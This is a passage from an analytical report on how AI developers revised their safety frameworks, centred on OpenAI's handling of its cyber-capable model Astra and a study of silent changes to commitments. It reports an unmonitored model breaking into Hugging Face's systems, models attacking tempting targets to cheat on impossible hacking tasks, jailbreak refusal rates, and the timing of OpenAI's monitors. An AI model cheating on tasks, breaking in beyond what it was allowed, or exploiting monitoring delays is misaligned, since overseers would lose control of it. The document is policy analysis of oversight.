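In 2023, OpenAI set its critical level for persuasion at a model that could convince almost anyone to act against their own interest, and called such a model a powerful weapon for controlling nation-states. In 2025, it removed persuasion from the framework, saying that it did not fit the criteria and that many of the problems needed solutions from society as a whole. OpenAI said it would instead rely on rules against using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and on investigations of influence operations.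 Those measures govern how people use a model, whereas the old rule could have stopped OpenAI from releasing one. OpenAI cited no evidence that persuasive models had become less dangerous, so this was threshold drift, though the company announced it openly.

OpenAI gave more reasons for moving nuclear weapons to its research list. It said that building one takes classified knowledge and material that is very hard to get, and that nobody can fully study the danger outside a classified setting. The obstacles to building a bomb are a reason to worry less, but they were just as large in 2023. The difficulty of studying the danger is not evidence of how large it is. Still, OpenAI explained the change, which Anthropic did not do when it removed nuclear weapons from its policy in 2026.

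OpenAI made its threshold for cyberattacks stricter. Under the 2023 wording, the company could easily have argued that no model had reached the critical level, because nobody could show that a model can break into all software. The new wording ruled out that argument. In both versions, a model given only a general goal could also reach the critical level by planning and carrying out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets.

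### An exemption outside the change log

OpenAI's log of twelve changes at the back of version 2 omits an exemption, found in a footnote, for models made from other models. A developer can make such a model by distilling the original (training a smaller model on its outputs), fine-tuning it (training it further, often for a narrow purpose) or quantising it (storing its numbers less precisely to save memory). If the original did not reach the High level, the new model ordinarily needs no additional safety measures unless OpenAI has reason to believe it is significantly more capable than the original.

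The exemption is sensible for distilled and quantised models, which are usually weaker than the original, but fine-tuning can strengthen a particular ability. OpenAI acknowledged this in 2023, when it promised to test versions of its models that it had fine-tuned for misuse. Version 2 mentions such tests only as an example of what to do before releasing a model for anyone to download. The exemption also depends on OpenAI noticing a jump in ability, which is hard to do without testing for one.

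The exemption is narrow and may never have let a dangerous model through, but a reader who relied on the change log would not have known about it.

### A halt without a standard

If a model has Critical capability in cybersecurity, version 2 requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified standards for safeguards and security controls at that level. OpenAI had not specified any such standards in April 2025. The appendix gives several pages of examples for High models, such as filters that block harmful requests and limits on who can access a model's files, but none for Critical models.

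OpenAI expected to close the gap, writing that "we expect to further update this Preparedness Framework before reaching such a level". With that update, its engineers would have known what to build before they needed it. NIH had set out requirements first in 1976, when it described what a P4 laboratory needed, so scientists could build one and others could check it. OpenAI did not publish its update in the almost 16 months between releasing version 2 and first warning about Astra. In May 2026 it published a separate document for legal purposes, its Frontier Governance Framework, and wrote there that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach.

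The rule was also unclear in ways that would matter later. OpenAI had not said whether "specified" meant published, or whether a halt would cover later versions of the same model. In version 2, it listed the halt in a column of "guidelines" and elsewhere wrote only that Critical models need sufficient safeguards during development, which suggests that work could continue with those safeguards in place.

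OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, but the chief executive or someone he designates makes the final decision and can act without the group. Only the board, through its safety and security committee, can overrule him.

### The dispute of February 2026

An argument over the High level had already shown how much the framework's requirements depended on interpretation. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model and the first model of any kind that it treated as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives the same month for that milestone. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing the model without the safeguards against misalignment that the framework required. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous. It said it had meant to require those safeguards only for models that could also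 act on their own over long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown that ability in its tests.

OpenAI and the watchdog could both cite the same table row to support their interpretations. The requirements for High models include safeguards against misalignment before large-scale use inside the company, with no exception for models that lack autonomy. In the next column, OpenAI's description of the danger of a model getting past the company's own controls begins "In conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability". OpenAI's interpretation is therefore possible, but the watchdog's is the more natural reading of the requirement itself.

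OpenAI was also relying on an ability that is hard to measure. Version 2 lists long-range autonomy as a research topic and sets no threshold for it. If a safeguard is required only when a model has this ability, a developer can avoid it by deciding that its model lacks the ability.

### August: the warning and the pauses

OpenAI reached its first conclusion about Astra on the night of 6 August 2026 and announced it the next day. After several days of internal tests, the company wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), "we cannot rule out critical cyber capabilities". It made the cautious choice not to wait for proof, as Anthropic had with Claude Opus 4 in 2025.

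OpenAI then paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its new security requirements. It extended monitoring to every use of the model as an agent, including in training and testing, and promised to let government agencies and selected safety organisations test the model. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that development would slow until the right safeguards were in place, as the framework required. Read strictly, version 2 of the framework called for a halt until OpenAI had specified a standard, but some work on Astra continued.

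OpenAI also said it would eventually release the model, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (10 August 2026). OpenAI had not yet finished testing Astra or building the safeguards. It was treating deployment as settled, with only the date and conditions left to decide.

On 18 August OpenAI gave a fuller account in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It had paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It was also delaying its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it did smaller ones. Astra was only part of the reason. OpenAI was also responding to an incident earlier that summer, when a different unreleased model, which it was not monitoring, broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during a test (Constantin,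 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

In the new monitoring system, detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token (a word or piece of a word) it produces. They pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which use more computing power to examine the model's reasoning, its actions and the wider sequence of events. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes. If the problem looks like a serious security violation, staff have another 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they should pause the activity. Even if everyone meets these targets, a model could keep acting for about an hour after the detectors first noticed something.

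OpenAI said monitoring takes roughly 20 per cent as much computing as the inference it monitors, which is the computing a model uses to produce outputs. Constantin overstates this as a fifth of the machine. If half of a training run's computing goes on producing outputs and half on learning from them, monitoring adds about 10 per cent to the run, which is still a lot. OpenAI now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools on models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, its previous flagship. For Astra, it requires monitoring whenever the model uses tools.

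OpenAI also said on 18 August that it would "evolve" the Preparedness Framework to bring these safeguards together. Ten days later, before publishing any revision, it restarted the large training run. It said it had put new safety and security requirements in place by then, though it continued to hold back some smaller experimental runs.

### September: Critical, and safe enough to release

On 1 September OpenAI confirmed that Astra was Critical in cybersecurity, the first of its models to reach that level in any category. Astra scored 100 per cent on a public test of turning known flaws into working attacks. Because it might have seen the answers in training, OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra did much better than Sol on this test, and it also found and used two flaws that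 nobody had reported. In expert-led tests it built an attack that took over a computer when the browser opened a single file. It also combined several flaws in a well-protected operating system to gain full control from an ordinary account.

In the same post, OpenAI declared that Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm for release" and gave two main sets of results.

The first concerned misuse. Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in OpenAI's collection of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's refusals) for cyberattacks, compared with 59 per cent for Sol. That is a large improvement, but the refusal rate alone cannot show that the risk is low, because attackers can try more than once. If someone had ten jailbreaks and each had an independent 8.5 per cent chance of working, the chance that at least one would work would be 1 − 0.915¹⁰, or about 59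 per cent. Real jailbreaks are not independent, and OpenAI has other defences, including filters outside the model and stricter treatment of accounts it considers risky.

The other results concerned a model causing harm without being asked. OpenAI gave models extremely hard or impossible hacking tasks and left tempting targets in the surrounding systems that a model could cheat by attacking. Sol, with its usual safeguards off, went after them in 56 per cent of tests, and Astra never did. This is good evidence that OpenAI's training changed the behaviour it was meant to change. It is weaker evidence about situations unlike the test, and OpenAI wrote that it still needed monitoring as a second layer of defence. The monitors on the released model can stop suspicious activity automatically.

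Version 2 says that OpenAI will identify a way to measure each safeguard and a level of effectiveness that the safeguard has to reach. The 1 September post reports that Astra refused 91.5 per cent of the jailbreaks, but it does not give the rate required to pass. If OpenAI had published a required rate in April 2025, readers could have compared the two.

The release began two days later, according to *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (Ruberry, 2026), which also reports OpenAI's claim that the model surpassed Anthropic's best. OpenAI planned to extend access to paying ChatGPT users and software developers over the following week (Horne, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra*). It restricted the most advanced cybersecurity abilities to a small group of testers and planned to give defenders wider access later. *OpenAI says upcoming model is so capable it requires stronger guardrails*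 (AsiaOne, 2026) reports that officials had presented these protections as a condition of the launch during a press briefing on 1 September.

OpenAI expected the safeguards to interrupt more legitimate work at launch than it "ultimately" intended, and planned to adjust them. Relaxing them would be an ordinary revision if OpenAI found in its records that certain blocks catch only harmless requests, but drift if it did so because customers complained. Outsiders will need data on those blocks to tell the difference.

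### Who checked the decision

OpenAI made every decision about Astra, from its classification to its release, though outsiders contributed evidence. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the technical report released with the model, has sections on alignment tests by the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, a company that studies deceptive behaviour in AI.

In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team in July. OpenAI denied this and said the team still existed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). If the report was right, OpenAI broke up the group responsible for assessing catastrophic risks about a month before it had to assess its most dangerous model. By OpenAI's account, the change was a reorganisation that outsiders cannot easily judge.

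Either way, OpenAI would not have broken its own policy. The 2023 framework gave the Preparedness team duties including research, evaluations, forecasts and regular reports to the Safety Advisory Group. Version 2 assigned duties to the advisory group, the company's leaders and the board committee, but did not mention the team.

### Is there a written standard now?

OpenAI's post of 1 September contains the closest thing to a public standard for Critical models in cybersecurity. OpenAI wrote that its safeguards must "robustly prevent" malicious users from attacking well-protected systems with Astra, and must quickly detect and contain harmful actions by the model itself. OpenAI attached no measurements to these aims and published them on the day it announced that Astra had met them.

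Four weeks later, OpenAI went further on training with *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September. It argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, the kind of evidence-based argument that the nuclear and aviation industries use. OpenAI, which had restarted its own large run a month earlier, described its guidelines as early and said it was still "working on a framework to codify these practices".

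In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described the company's safeguards at each stage of a model's life. That month OpenAI's *Safety* page also listed new posts on a system for tracking and stopping AI workloads and on a new cybersecurity product, GPT-6 Cyber. But by early December 2026 there was no sign of version 3 of the Preparedness Framework or of a separate document setting out the Critical standard. OpenAI may have a more detailed standard internally. It wrote in August that it had "defined and started implementing" stronger security requirements, and version 2 does not require a standard to be public.

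### Did the threshold work?

There is a good case that it did. OpenAI announced the danger as soon as it suspected one, accepted delays and a large computing bill, and restricted access to the abilities that worried it most. It changed both the model and the systems around it, and its tests showed large improvements, whereas NASA's launch constraint on the shuttle's booster joints led to little more than a presentation at each review. OpenAI was also more direct than Anthropic, which put its own November declaration in the documents for a share sale. It also made no public use of its clause on competitors.

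The threshold's share of the delay is harder to determine. OpenAI began the two-week training pause in response to the break-in, and would probably have needed better monitoring even without the framework. The threshold itself led to the extra monitoring of Astra, the strictest security for work on it and, probably, the limits on who could use its hacking abilities. OpenAI began releasing Astra 27 days after the first warning, but has not said when it would otherwise have done so.

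The case against OpenAI is that Version 2 called for a halt and the company carried out a selective pause instead. It did not mention the halt in any of its three announcements about Astra between 7 August and 1 September, and described the framework as requiring stronger safeguards. A defender could argue that the halt no longer applied because OpenAI specified its standard internally within days, but nobody outside the company can check that. A rule also does little to restrain a company that can satisfy it by writing a private document.

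Weakening the halt was threshold drift, because the new evidence showed that the model was more dangerous than its predecessors. OpenAI did have relevant evidence for its separate decision to release Astra, because better safeguards can reduce the risk from a more capable model. It is unclear whether the safeguards reduced the risk enough, since OpenAI had not said beforehand how much reduction it would require.

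OpenAI could still write the standard, but Astra is already in use. A standard stricter than Astra's safeguards would imply that the company released the model too early, so it has a reason to require no more than it has already done. Thiokol's engineers likewise took their minimum temperature for Challenger from the coldest earlier flight.

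## Google DeepMind, xAI and a count of revisions across twelve developers

OpenAI's change log for version 2 omitted the exemption for models made from other models. Google DeepMind and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, have also loosened promises in ways that are easy to miss, sometimes by changing a single word. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) examined how common this is by tracing 710 commitments through twelve revisions of developers' safety frameworks. Most of the changes to existing promises loosened them, and developers often did not disclose this.

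### Google DeepMind's wording

Like Anthropic, Google DeepMind has a capability threshold for models that speed up AI research. Under version 2.0 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), published in February, a model crossed the threshold if it could substantially accelerate AI progress "(e.g. 2x) from 2020-2024 rates", or had already done so. Under version 3.0, published that September, a model crossed it only if it "has been used" to make progress substantially faster than "historical rates".

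The new wording has no figure and no fixed period for comparison. It also omits the word "can", so a model able to double the pace of research would not cross the threshold until someone had used it to do so. Waiting has some merit, because a company can measure past progress more reliably than it can predict a model's effect. The "2x" was also only an example, so Google DeepMind did not give up a firm limit. But outsiders can check a figure. METR could calculate a speed-up of 1.97x at Anthropic and argue about whether that was close enough to 2, and nobody can do that with "substantially".

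Google DeepMind also loosened its promise to update the safety cases it writes for dangerous models. Version 2.0 of its framework stated that after a release the safety case "will be updated" through further testing and new analysis of threats. Version 3.0 states that it "may be updated if deemed necessary". The company also deleted a sentence saying that its response to a dangerous model might include pausing release or further development. That sentence promised little, since it also used the word "may", but it was the framework's only mention of stopping development.

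Some changes in version 3.0 made the framework stricter. Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation, five months after OpenAI had removed persuasion from its own framework, and began to require a review before large-scale internal use of models that speed up AI research. For one type of cyberattack, Google DeepMind had compared a model's help with what attackers could do using the AI tools of 2024. It now compares all such help with a world without generative AI, which makes the added danger look larger.

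Google DeepMind (2025) announced that it had "sharpened" its threshold definitions, although it had removed a number from the threshold for faster AI research. The company gave no evidence that faster AI research had become less dangerous, so the new wording was drift, though on a small scale.

Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026), by contrast, strengthened more commitments than it weakened. Zhu counted ten strengthened, six weakened and eleven new. The framework added lower thresholds for some dangers, so that the company has to assess them before they become severe. It also recommended stronger security against insiders and well-resourced criminals, whereas Anthropic had excluded more insiders from its own security standard a year earlier.

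This time Google DeepMind included a list of six changes in the framework. The list omitted one change, which was that the company would now "review" the framework at least once a year, rather than "update" it as previously promised. Google DeepMind also did not restore the "2x". It wrote that it may decide on specific safeguards only when a model reaches a threshold, which could leave it choosing a standard for a model it had already built, as OpenAI did with Astra.

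### xAI's limits

xAI published a draft framework in February 2025 and a final version that August. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, compared the two. They found that xAI had written "would" in the draft where it later wrote "may". In the draft it committed to having outside experts test its safeguards. In the final version it said only that it may give such experts unredacted copies of its publications. The draft also committed xAI to notifying the police immediately of an imminent threat, but under the final version it "may" notify them if it decides that this is warranted. A company doesn't need a policy to give itself permission to call the police, so the new sentence commits xAI to nothing.

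xAI also removed the draft's specific capability thresholds from the final version. The timing of this change is more troubling, because the thresholds were gone about a month after a model had passed some of them. Stelling and colleagues noted that Grok 4, which xAI released in July, had exceeded the draft's thresholds in tests of hacking ability. xAI could fairly reply that it had labelled the document a draft, but it did not explain the change.

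xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025), the August version, did set two numerical limits for releasing a model. The model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and it had to be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether a model lies under pressure. The second limit was very loose, since a model that lied 49 per cent of the time would have passed. But both were definite, which is unusual in these frameworks.

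In December xAI renamed the document the *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) and stated there that it complied with California's new law on frontier AI. Six months later it dropped both numerical limits. The *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026) also covers manipulation and requires a full risk assessment at least once a year. In it, xAI promises to proceed with a model only if its risks "are determined to be acceptable". That promise sounds firmer than anything in the August version, but xAI itself decides what is acceptable and no longer gives a figure. Zhu found no changelog, announcement or other explanation for any of xAI's revisions.

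xAI's wording may also be a poor guide to its conduct. Fortune's *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4* (2025) reported that the company had released that model without a safety report. Stelling and colleagues cite this as a failure to follow through, because xAI had committed in its framework to sharing test results.

### How Zhu counted silent changes

Zhu, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, collected every retrievable public version of the frameworks that twelve developers published after a 2024 AI summit in Seoul. Seven developers had issued more than one version, for a total of nineteen revisions, of which Zhu traced twelve. Most of the others came with a redline, a marked-up copy showing every edit, so no change could go unnoticed.

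The method has four steps.

1. List every commitment in the old version, meaning any statement in which the developer binds itself to a practice, however weakly.
2. Find the matching passage in the new version, and record whether the developer kept, strengthened, weakened, removed or moved the commitment. A commitment with no predecessor counts as added.
3. Decide whether the change is material. It is if it alters the commitment's scope, its threshold or trigger, who has to act, how strongly the developer is bound, what the developer discloses, or what follows from a result.
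4. Read the developer's own account of the revision and nothing else. The change is announced if a reader would learn that this commitment had changed and in which direction. It is partially announced if the account mentions the commitment, or a recognisable group of commitments, without saying how it changed. Otherwise it is silent.

For example, Zhu matched the old and new definitions of Google DeepMind's research threshold, judged that the threshold had changed materially and recorded a weakening. Google DeepMind had described the definitions only as sharper in its announcement, so Zhu classed the change as partially announced.

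If a revision contains *M* material changes, of which *P* are partially announced and *S* are silent, the silent revision rate has two forms:

- Strict rate = (*S* + *P*) ÷ *M*
- Lenient rate = *S* ÷ *M*

Google DeepMind made 32 material changes in version 3.0. Zhu classed 8 as announced, 11 as partially announced and 13 as silent. The strict rate, which counts both silent and partially announced changes, is 75 per cent (24 of 32). The lenient rate, which counts only silent changes, is 41 per cent (13 of 32).

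### What the count found

| Revision | Material changes | Weakened, removed or moved | Strengthened | Added | Strict rate | Lenient rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 1.0 to 2.0 | 79 | 47 | 10 | 22 | 56% | 15% |
| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 | 86 | 56 | 4 | 26 | 67% | 31% |
| OpenAI, first version to version 2 | 42 | 30 | 2 | 10 | 57% | 24% |
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | 32 | 17 | 7 | 8 | 75% | 41% |
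| Google DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1 | 27 | 6 | 10 | 11 | 48% | 11% |
| Meta, 1.1 to 2 | 81 | 11 | 13 | 57 | 67% | 42% |
| Microsoft, 2025 to 2026 | 21 | 9 | 4 | 8 | 86% | 62% |
| Naver (South Korea), 2024 to 2026 | 24 | 11 | 4 | 9 | 71% | 25% |
| xAI, four revisions combined | 88 | 43 | 23 | 22 | No account | No account |

Across the eight revisions that came with an account, readers could not fully identify 252 of 392 material changes, a strict rate of 64 per cent. The lenient rate was 30 per cent. These figures exclude xAI, which had no account to compare with the text. Counting all 88 of its changes as silent would raise the strict rate to 71 per cent.

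Anthropic's account of version 3.0 ran to more than 14,000 words, yet 58 of the 86 changes were silent on the strict reading. Anthropic explained at length why it was giving up the pause commitment but did not mention that it had also dropped a promise to keep a list of other abilities that might need stronger safeguards. Developers that listed more separate changes tended to have lower rates of silent changes, although eight revisions are too few to establish a pattern.

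OpenAI listed twelve changes in version 2 but left out the exemption in its footnote and a change to outside testing. In 2023 it had promised to keep giving outside researchers and governments access to its models for testing, but version 2 made outside testing optional. Microsoft now discusses improvements to its framework every twelve months instead of every six. Its changelog described this as "adjusting the update cadence to align with regulatory obligations", without saying that the interval had doubled.

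Meta was more direct about a more important change. Its changelog listed both the old rule for a model that reached the high-risk level, "Do not release", and the new one, "Deploy with mitigations". But in March 2025 Meta had replaced its framework with an edited file that kept the same version number. After the edit, the framework no longer covered models that only match the best existing ones.

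Zhu also found that 230 of 306 material changes to existing commitments (75 per cent) weakened, removed or moved the commitment. Among changes with an account, 70 per cent of weakenings were silent on the strict reading, compared with 52 per cent of strengthenings.

### How far the figures hold up

The 75 per cent figure leaves out the 173 commitments that developers added, so it counts old promises that were weakened but not completely new ones. If all the additions counted as strengthenings, the share of weakenings would fall to 230 of 479, or 48 per cent. Counting them all that way is too generous, because some are minor and others replace something stronger, as when Anthropic replaced its promise to pause with risk reports. A third of the additions also came from a single revision by Meta.

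Another 54 changes both loosened and tightened promises, and Zhu's rules count these as weakenings. If they are left out, the share of weakenings is 70 per cent; if they are all counted as strengthenings, it is about 58 per cent. So developers loosened their existing promises more often than they tightened them, even on the assumption that favours them most. But this does not mean that three quarters of all their changes weakened their frameworks.

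Each commitment counts equally in all these figures, whether it concerns a pause in development or the date of a meeting. Zhu also did not ask whether new evidence justified a change, so a weakening in this count could be a sensible revision or threshold drift.

The finding that developers are quieter about weakenings is less secure. On the lenient reading, developers were silent about 33 per cent of weakenings and 30 per cent of strengthenings, a gap that chance could easily produce. They therefore mentioned the subject of a weakened commitment about as often as that of a strengthened one, but were less likely to state the direction of the change when it was a weakening. The result depends on the line between announced and partially announced changes, where human and AI coders would find it hardest to agree. When two more AI models coded a sample of 50 items as announced, partially announced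 or silent, their agreement with Zhu was below the usual minimum even for tentative conclusions.

The lenient rate also depends on that kind of judgement. It was 53 per cent before Zhu re-examined the disputed cases and moved many from silent to partially announced. The strict rate fell only slightly, from 67 to 64 per cent.

Weakenings were more often silent than strengthenings in seven of the eight revisions. If direction made no difference, a result at least that lopsided would occur about once in 28 times. But some comparisons rest on very few cases, since OpenAI strengthened only two commitments and Anthropic only four in version 3.0.

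Zhu wrote the rules, made the final decisions and had a hypothesis to test, and no second person coded the data independently. The other coders were all versions of Claude, which Anthropic makes, and Anthropic's revisions account for 42 per cent of the changes in the silence figures. This does not seem to explain the main result, since without Anthropic the strict rate is 66 per cent and the share of weakenings is 67 per cent. But that comparison would not reveal a mistake that every version of Claude makes about every company's text, so a check by independent human readers would be useful.

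### Why developers leave changes out

Zhu considers two explanations from the study of organisations. One is structural secrecy, Vaughan's term for how a division of work can hide a problem without anyone concealing it. The people who write a changelog know what they meant to change, so they describe the revision by theme. For example, they may say they made the rules on safeguards more flexible without noticing each promise this affected. This is consistent with the finding that developers announced a third of all changes only partially.

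Structural secrecy does not explain why a developer would say less about weakening its framework than about strengthening it. To explain that, Zhu uses the organisation scholar Nils Brunsson's idea of organised hypocrisy, in which an organisation shows outsiders one thing and does another. If a framework exists partly to reassure the public, its developer has a reason to advertise new protections and say less about those it has loosened. Zhu does not accuse anyone of doing this on purpose, and suggests that the people who write a changelog may simply be enthusiastic about what they have added.

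The evidence favours the first explanation. The difference between weakenings and strengthenings disappears on the lenient reading, and on the strict reading developers also made 62 per cent of their additions silently. Google DeepMind's use of "sharpened" fits the second explanation, but a few such examples cannot show how common such wording is.

### A duty to list every change

Zhu proposes requiring developers to list each material change to a commitment and say whether it strengthens or weakens the commitment, in a form that readers can check against the text. European and Californian rules already require developers to explain their revisions, but a developer can give reasons for a revision without listing every change in it.

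A developer could meet most of this duty with a redline, which would take little work because it already has both texts. Zhu tested one for Anthropic's version 3.1 and found that it marked all five material changes, while the written summaries left two unclear or unmentioned. Zhu counted four of the five as weakenings, although Anthropic had presented that version mainly as a clarification. However, the redline did not make clear whether two of the changes strengthened or weakened the policy, and a long redline could hide an important edit among hundreds of trivial ones. A list of the material changes that labels each as a strengthening or a weakening would help with both problems, if the developer labeled them honestly.

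Readers also need the old versions. Anthropic has a separate compliance document with a changelog covering four versions, but Zhu could find only the latest version on the company's portal, so nobody outside the company can check the changelog against the earlier ones.

The duty would make developers more open but would not stop them from loosening a limit. Meta's change from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations" would already have satisfied it. The duty would have made more difference with OpenAI's exemption or xAI's numerical limits, because critics could have objected when each company made the change, without having to discover it first.

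### How strong the promises were

A list of changes shows whether a promise has become weaker, but not whether it was strong to begin with. Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI assessed the frameworks of twelve developers against 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each criterion from 0 to 100 per cent, giving lower marks to phrases such as "we may consider" than to firm commitments. They gave equal weight to four areas.

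| Developer | Overall | Identifying risks | Analysing risks | Reducing risks | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% |
| Meta | 21% | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% |
| xAI | 16% | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% |
| Median of all twelve | 18% | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% |
| Best score on every criterion combined | 54% | 47% | 39% | 54% | 75% |

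The Canadian company Cohere had the lowest overall score, 8 per cent. All twelve developers scored below 25 per cent for defining, in terms that outsiders could verify, how much risk they would accept. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that the standard is deliberately demanding for a young industry, and that they scored whether a promise exists, not its quality. They also disclose that SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third with 24 per cent.

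As the bottom row of the table shows, a developer that copied the best existing promise on every criterion would score 54 per cent, three times the median. This suggests that companies could promise much more without waiting for new research, particularly on governance, where they could borrow from older industries. But some of the best promises come from companies that don't build the most capable models, and a strict rule is easy to promise if a company never expects it to apply.

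Stelling and colleagues lowered several of Google DeepMind's and xAI's scores when those companies revised their frameworks. They finished scoring before Anthropic replaced version 2.2 of its policy with version 3.0, so the highest score in the table is for a policy that still contained the pause commitment.

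## Standards bodies and legislators: who now sets the limits

In aviation, failures that would prevent a safe landing must happen less than once in a billion flight hours, or about once in 114,000 years of continuous flying. The general standards for AI contain no such numerical limit. Legislators in California, New York and the European Union have begun to write frontier safety frameworks into law, but they let each developer decide how much risk is too much.

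### What the general standards leave open

*Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) compares five developers' frameworks with international risk management standards. One of those standards, ISO/IEC 23894, applies general risk management to AI. It advises an organisation to decide how it will define and measure consequences and likelihood, keep its measurements consistent, and treat several risks that occur together, but it leaves the choice of limit to the organisation.

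ISO/IEC 42001, which covers how an organisation manages its AI work as a whole, lets the organisation set its own risk criteria. The 2023 AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) does not prescribe a risk tolerance either. OpenAI cites both as influences in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote for regulators, but a company could follow either and still accept a great deal of risk.

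Standards bodies have reasons for leaving the number out. One standard has to serve both hospitals and banks, and ISO reviews its standards only every five years, while a developer may release several models in a single year. Ziosi and colleagues still found that the standards would improve on current practice, because they call for an organisation to justify its criteria and connect them to the severity and likelihood of harm. Developers usually leave that connection implicit.

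Standards also define risk differently. The medical device standard defines it by the probability and severity of harm. ISO 31000, the general standard behind ISO/IEC 23894, defines it as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives". A company's objectives may include public safety, but they also include revenue and market share.

### How the industry agreed on a biosafety threshold

The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, has come closer to a shared limit. Its *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) compares the frameworks of six members (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and draws on discussions with experts from universities, industry and government. It reports slight variations on one threshold: whether a model can significantly help people with limited scientific expertise to obtain, produce or deploy biological threats, compared with the other resources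 available to them.

The Forum's members agree less than their shared wording suggests. The Forum acknowledged that "significant" has no agreed definition, so each developer must use its own judgement. As a baseline for comparison, OpenAI and Anthropic use the resources available in a fixed year, whereas Amazon and Meta used whatever was currently available. The Forum saw the advantage of a fixed year but worried that it might be too inflexible, and left the question open.

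The Forum also recommended using the threshold mainly to decide when to do more tests or add safeguards, because someone with good instructions still needs a laboratory and dangerous materials. This caution is sensible, but it means that no developer has to stop because a model has crossed the threshold.

Like HSE, the Forum started from existing practice, but it reviewed what its own members had written over the previous two years rather than the risks people already bore. This was a reasonable way to find out what the members agreed on, but it could not show whether they had set the threshold in the right place.

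### Fifty people or a billion dollars

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act are the first American state laws to use figures to define catastrophic harm from frontier models. Their main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The figures changed as legislators negotiated.

| Text | People harmed | Financial harm |
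|---|---|---|
| SB 53, earlier version | More than 100 killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion in damage to rights in money or property |
| SB 53, as enacted in September 2025 | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion in damage to property or loss of it |
| RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025 | 100 or more killed or seriously injured | At least $1 billion in damage to rights in money or property |
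| RAISE Act, final version of March 2026 | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion in damage to property or loss of it |
| OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, May 2026 | More than 50 killed | $1 billion in property damage or losses |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | Thousands killed or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage |

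Both states halved the casualty threshold in their laws, which widened the range of accidents covered, but they weakened much of the rest. *SB 53* (2025), by California's Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, lists changes made "to address opposition concerns". Legislators dropped independent audits, which the committee had earlier scheduled to begin in 2030 to give the new auditing profession time to grow. They narrowed several types of reportable incident to those that actually cause harm. They also cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, which is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for a company at the $500 million revenue threshold.

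New York made larger concessions. In June 2025 legislators passed the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), which barred large developers from releasing a model that would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". The attorney general could have sought a court order to enforce it, or fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The final version, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, omits the ban and lowers the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million.

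Governor Kathy Hochul had objected that the June bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The AI Alliance, whose members include IBM and Meta, similarly complained that the bill lacked clear standards, as IAPP's *NY sends AI frontier model bill to the governor's desk* reports. These complaints were fair, because the bill never defined an unreasonable risk. Legislators could have added a definition, but they removed the ban instead.

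In *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, Andrews attributes the changes to the bill to pressure from the technology industry. Hochul reportedly threatened to substitute California's text or veto the bill, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The sponsors kept some stricter provisions, including a requirement that developers report a serious incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California.

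Both laws specify how large a catastrophe must be but not how likely, requiring only that the risk be "foreseeable and material". HSE's criterion for major industrial accidents also starts at 50 deaths, but it includes a maximum frequency. The American laws don't, so their figures determine which risks a developer has to write about but not how much of each risk it may accept.

The definition is stricter than some companies' policies in one respect. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) excludes risks from information that people can already find in similar form, but only if they can find it in a source "other than a foundation model". A developer therefore can't exclude a risk because a rival's chatbot gives the same answers. New York copied this wording.

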